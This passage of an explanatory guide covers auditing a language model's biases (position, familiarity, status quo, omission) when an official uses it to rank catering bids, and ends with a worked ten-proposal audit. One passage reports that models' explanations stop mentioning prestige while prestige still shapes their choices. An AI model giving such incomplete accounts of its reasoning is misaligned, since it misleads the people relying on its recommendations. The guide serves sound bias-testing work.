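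Suppose two bids are equally good and the model picks the first one 80% of the time. It will pick the first bid in both calls 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the second bid in both calls 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% it picks the same caterer twice, and each caterer is equally likely to win. The rule removes the advantage of coming first, but it leaves 68% of these comparisons undecided and decides the rest by chance. To rule out chance, the official could ask ten times in each order, which takes 20 calls.

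If the model grades its preference, two calls also give a rough estimate of how much position matters. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts into numbers, from +2 when the first text is much better to −2 when the second is much better. If the incumbent comes first in call 1 and second in call 2:

incumbent's lead = (score in call 1 − score in call 2) ÷ 2

position effect = (score in call 1 + score in call 2) ÷ 2

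Suppose the model rates whichever bid is listed first as much better in call 1 (+2) and slightly better in call 2 (+1). The incumbent's lead is then 0.5 and the position effect is 1.5, so most of the +2 in call 1 came from the order. The estimate is less reliable near the ends of the scale, because no answer can go above +2.

Scoring each bid in a separate conversation prevents the order of the bids from affecting the scores, but it produces many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave two answers the same score out of 100 in 59.8% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. When the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison found the better one 78.5% of the time. Separate scoring can also introduce another form of position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B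 too often chose the score listed first in the marking scheme, and Gemma 3 27B the score listed last.

### Allowing "equal" as an answer

One way to try to reduce a model's reliance on position is to let it call two options equal. When Zarei and colleagues tried this with comparisons of summaries, outright reversals became less common in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six. The total also includes pairs where the model picked a winner in one order and answered "equal" in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2% of pairs, although only 12.8% of pairs were still outright reversals.

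This is less of a failure than it sounds, because three possible answers allow more ways to disagree than two, and moving from "A" to "equal" is a smaller change than moving from "A" to "B". But DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used "equal", and its reversals with the article first still rose from 53.2% to about 70%.

The option worked better when the judges considered each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries first. Adding both the option and the analysis to judging by criterion reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini, with the article last, disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%.

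Much of this stability came from ties. With both additions, the judges answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. These ties don't seem to be arbitrary. In the simpler test with a single overall verdict, the pairs of summaries that three of the judges called equal in both orders were somewhat more similar than the pairs for which they chose a winner both times (0.893 against 0.865 on a scale where 1 means identical). However, Zarei and colleagues didn't check the verdicts against people's preferences. An official who uses this method should expect fewer unreliable recommendations and many more ties.

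An unstable or tied verdict is still useful, because it often means the options are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research in which models and people also disagreed most about close pairs.

### How many calls does a long list need?

Comparing every pair of n options in both orders takes n × (n − 1) calls, which is 90 for 10 options and 9,900 for 100. Ranking the whole list at once takes only one call per order. In a simulation in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), ranking lists achieved a rank correlation of 0.93 with the equivalent of 1,500 calls, while 24 rounds of paired comparisons achieved 0.92 with the equivalent of 12,000.

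If the user needs only a winner, a knockout tournament takes even fewer calls. Each call that picks the best of L options eliminates L − 1 of them, so *ListK* (2026) calculates that finding the best of N options takes about N ÷ (L − 1) calls. For 100 proposals in groups of ten, that means 11 calls, or 22 if the model judges every group in two orders. The calculation assumes that the model never makes a mistake, but a good proposal in a bad position could be eliminated in the first round.

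For a shorter list, the official can have the model rank the proposals in several shuffled orders and average the ranks. The orders don't need careful planning. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared ten random orders of the scores in a marking scheme with ten orders that put every score in every position equally often, and found no clear difference in 10 of 12 cases. But removing position bias did not always bring the model's scores closer to people's.

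Combining a few shuffled orders may not be enough to make a model's choice consistent when the options are hard to tell apart. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) had a model choose among eight candidate database queries. After a reshuffle, the model made the same choice 19% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Combining four orders and adding a tie-break raised the rate to 33%, so the final choice still usually depended on the starting order.

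*When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (2026) describes a way to use fewer model calls when ranking many lists. The model ranks every list in two orders, then ranks only the least stable lists in four more. If a quarter of the lists need the extra calls, the average is 2 + 4 × 0.25, or 3 calls per list instead of 6.

### Hiding names

Replacing company names with codes is the direct remedy for familiarity bias, but it also removes any information about the company that the model could have drawn from the name.

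Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much information is lost when text is anonymized. They used transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. GPT-4o mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that a rating agency would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. When its estimate from the original text was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely. The figures for two anonymized versions were 4.7 and 4.9 points, so the estimates were less informative after anonymization.

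Anonymizing the texts lost information partly because the same sentence can mean different things for different companies. Laying off 10,000 workers may signal distress at a struggling retailer and cost control at a profitable technology company. But the anonymized texts also lacked many amounts and dates, and keeping the numbers restored much of the lost information. An official who hides a caterer's name can keep every price and inspection result, so the loss should be smaller.

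If the name stands for a real track record, the official can replace it with that record, such as the number of schools served and deliveries missed, and the results of the last five inspections. A model can weigh those figures for any firm, including one it has never encountered.

Models can also identify a company after its name has been hidden. When software replaced names with placeholders, GPT-4o mini still identified the company in 66.9% of the transcripts. This fell to 9.0% when a model rewrote the text until another check could not identify the company, and the rewritten texts were about as useful for predicting downgrades as the ones with placeholders. But rewriting could change the substance of a bid, so someone would have to compare the rewritten version with the original.

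Monaco and colleagues also tested whether models in their shopping experiment could identify brands without seeing their names. They removed all the names from 24 product pages and asked four models to guess each brand three times. The models were right 38% of the time. They always recognized two skincare pages from The Ordinary but never recognized a boat insurance page from Cattolica. Models are probably more likely to recognize a brand when asked to guess it than when ranking products, so 38% is an upper limit for an ordinary ranking task.

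If recognition had undone the effect of hiding the name, changing the name should have mattered less on the pages that were easy to recognize. Monaco and colleagues found no such relationship, although 24 pages are too few to rule it out. A model may have trouble recognizing a local caterer's bid, but it could identify a national firm from a slogan or the name of a menu.

### Exchanging the label and the default

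Codes don't remove the words "our current supplier". The official could delete them, but the incumbent may have real advantages that the model should consider. It is better to express those advantages as figures and then swap the "current supplier" label between the suppliers.

Suppose the incumbent would charge $440,000 for the year and the challenger $400,000, and changing caterers would cost the city $30,000. In the prompt, the official should give the totals, $440,000 and $430,000, and explain that they include all switching costs. In the exchanged version, the challenger is labeled the current supplier, but each firm's total stays the same. If the official also moved the $30,000 to the other firm, the totals would change, and a different recommendation would be reasonable.

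Other words near the label can also affect the answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that earlier prompts often mixed a status quo label, an option filled in beforehand and a hint that someone recommends it, and varies the three separately. A procurement form might contain all three, for example "current supplier", a box already ticked for renewal and a note that the department is satisfied. Swapping only the label would leave the other two in place.

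To check for a bias toward inaction, the official swaps which firm gets the contract if nobody votes, then asks which firm should get it, as in the test described earlier. When the question is about a quantity, such as the price per meal, it also helps to ask the reverse question. A model that advises against an increase should also explain why a decrease would be wrong. Each of these checks doubles the number of calls, because every version still has to be run with the options in both orders.

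### Instructions that help and instructions that backfire

Telling a model to ignore an irrelevant feature costs almost nothing but is a poor substitute for removing the feature. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them recommend one of ten papers for each of 250 research questions. Swapping the author names, citation counts and venues of prestigious and obscure papers, but not their titles or abstracts, changed 39% of the recommendations. Some of those changes may be random, because the models ran at their default settings.

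Telling the models to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions and citations reduced the changes in most of the five small open models, but made them more frequent in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment didn't test why the instruction backfired. The larger models may have relied more heavily on the venue, which the instruction apparently did not mention and which had mattered most in a pilot with three small models.

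Across the models, such instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the explanations much more than they reduced its effect on the choices. An official therefore can't conclude that a firm's reputation didn't affect the choice just because the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

*CogBias* reports similarly mixed results for warnings, such as an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. On opinion questions, where three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, warnings raised a measure of independence from position by 40.5%. When the models compared two texts, the measure hardly changed (−0.9%). Comparing bids is more like the second task, so a warning probably wouldn't help the official much.

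Warnings lowered accuracy on judgment tasks by 4.4%. Accuracy means that the model gave the same answer as it did when the prompt contained nothing meant to trigger a bias. The tasks tested status quo bias and three other biases, so the result for status quo bias alone could be better or worse.

For omission bias, Lee and colleagues tested four instructions on the deer story and the other 217 pairs in OMIT. The table gives the averages for their eight main models:

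| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| State a general moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Both instructions that asked for an early answer increased omission bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when a dilemma is hard and then uses its remaining reasoning to justify that choice. Asking the model to imagine the reversed default increased the bias most, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 6% to 68%. A tester should therefore present the reversed version in a separate conversation instead of asking the model to imagine it.

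The two helpful instructions replaced part of the omission bias with action bias. Step-by-step reasoning cut Gemma 3 27B's omission bias from 30% to 4% but raised its action bias from 5% to 23%, so the model went from favoring inaction to favoring action. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered Llama 3.1 70B's overall consistency from 84% to 75%.

Instructing models to state a principle first failed badly with one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose from 49% to 90%. The other seven models gave consistent answers 76% of the time on average with this instruction, slightly more than the 74% for step-by-step reasoning. An official would have to test the instruction on the model in use before relying on it.

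### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helps most when the facts point to a right answer. Besides their four-answer test, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. DeepSeek models were less sensitive to its position in thinking mode. Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which thinking improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. On about two thirds of them, the model had become better at comparing conflicting documents or finding the relevant one. Thinking could therefore help a model assess a bid whose price list contradicts its cover letter.

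Reasoning takes more time and computation and can lower accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek-V4 on the four-answer test. In the experiment where models played both the old AI system and its replacement, reasoning reduced the contradictions, but many remained.

Simply asking for more output is less useful. In Jhang's study, asking models to attach weights to several estimates, rather than just give the estimates, raised their average error on probability questions by 2.75 percentage points. Working through the arithmetic in a few steps brought the error close to zero. When two bids are nearly equal and no calculation can decide between them, longer reasoning may only add justification for an arbitrary choice.

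### Changing the model's internal numbers

Developers and researchers with access to a model's internals can also try steering, which means subtracting a pattern associated with biased prompts as the model runs. In *CogBias*, steering reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen2.5-72B lost 19 points with the setting for judgment biases and 10.8 with the one for information-processing biases, but about one point or less with the other two settings.

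A loss of 19 points would make the model worse at reading the bids. The method also can't yet target status quo bias alone, since random changes worked almost as well. An official who uses an ordinary chatbot can't apply the method.

### A worked audit of ten proposals

Suppose ten caterers submit proposals and the official wants a model to choose three for interviews. Proposal C comes from the current supplier, a national firm. The official replaces all names with codes, removes the word "current" and adds any switching costs to the prices. A first run of ten rankings, each with the proposals in a new random order, puts C fourth, just behind D. Since small biases matter most between close competitors, the official uses C and D for the exchanges:

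| Version | What changes | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 10 |
| Plain, repeated | Only the random orders | 10 |
| Label | C is the current supplier | 10 |
| Label exchanged | D is the current supplier | 10 |
| Default | C gets an interview unless the panel objects | 10 |
| Default exchanged | D gets an interview unless the panel objects | 10 |
| Names | All the real names return | 10 |
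| Names exchanged | C and D trade names | 10 |

The audit takes 80 calls, each in a new conversation. If the proposals average 2,000 words, the input totals about 1.6 million words. Before looking at the results, the official should write down which changes will count as a problem.

The table shows invented average ranks for the five best proposals. The names and defaults, let's say, made no difference larger than 0.2 places:

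| Proposal | Plain | Plain, repeated | Label on C | Label on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| C | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| E | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The ranks differ by at most 0.2 places between the two plain versions, and this difference is due to chance. Moving the label from D to C improves C's rank by much more, 1.4 places, and gives C the third interview. The prices already include the switching costs, so the label should not have mattered. A and B stay in the top three in every version.

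The official can accept the model's advice to interview A and B, but people should decide between C and D. People should also decide between the third and fourth proposals if the gap between them is no larger than the difference between the two plain runs, even if no exchange reverses their order. If the exchanges affect two or more of the three places, people should read all ten proposals.

The people who compare C and D should not see the model's ranking or know which firm is the incumbent. A few human comparisons can also improve the ranking as a whole. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that corrects several model judges for position bias, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring their results closer to people's preferences.

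The reviewers should also compare one pair that the model ranked consistently, such as B and E. All eight versions could share the same mistake, such as a preference for longer proposals, and swapping names or labels would not reveal it. If the reviewers clearly prefer E, they should also read the other proposals, even if the ranking was stable.
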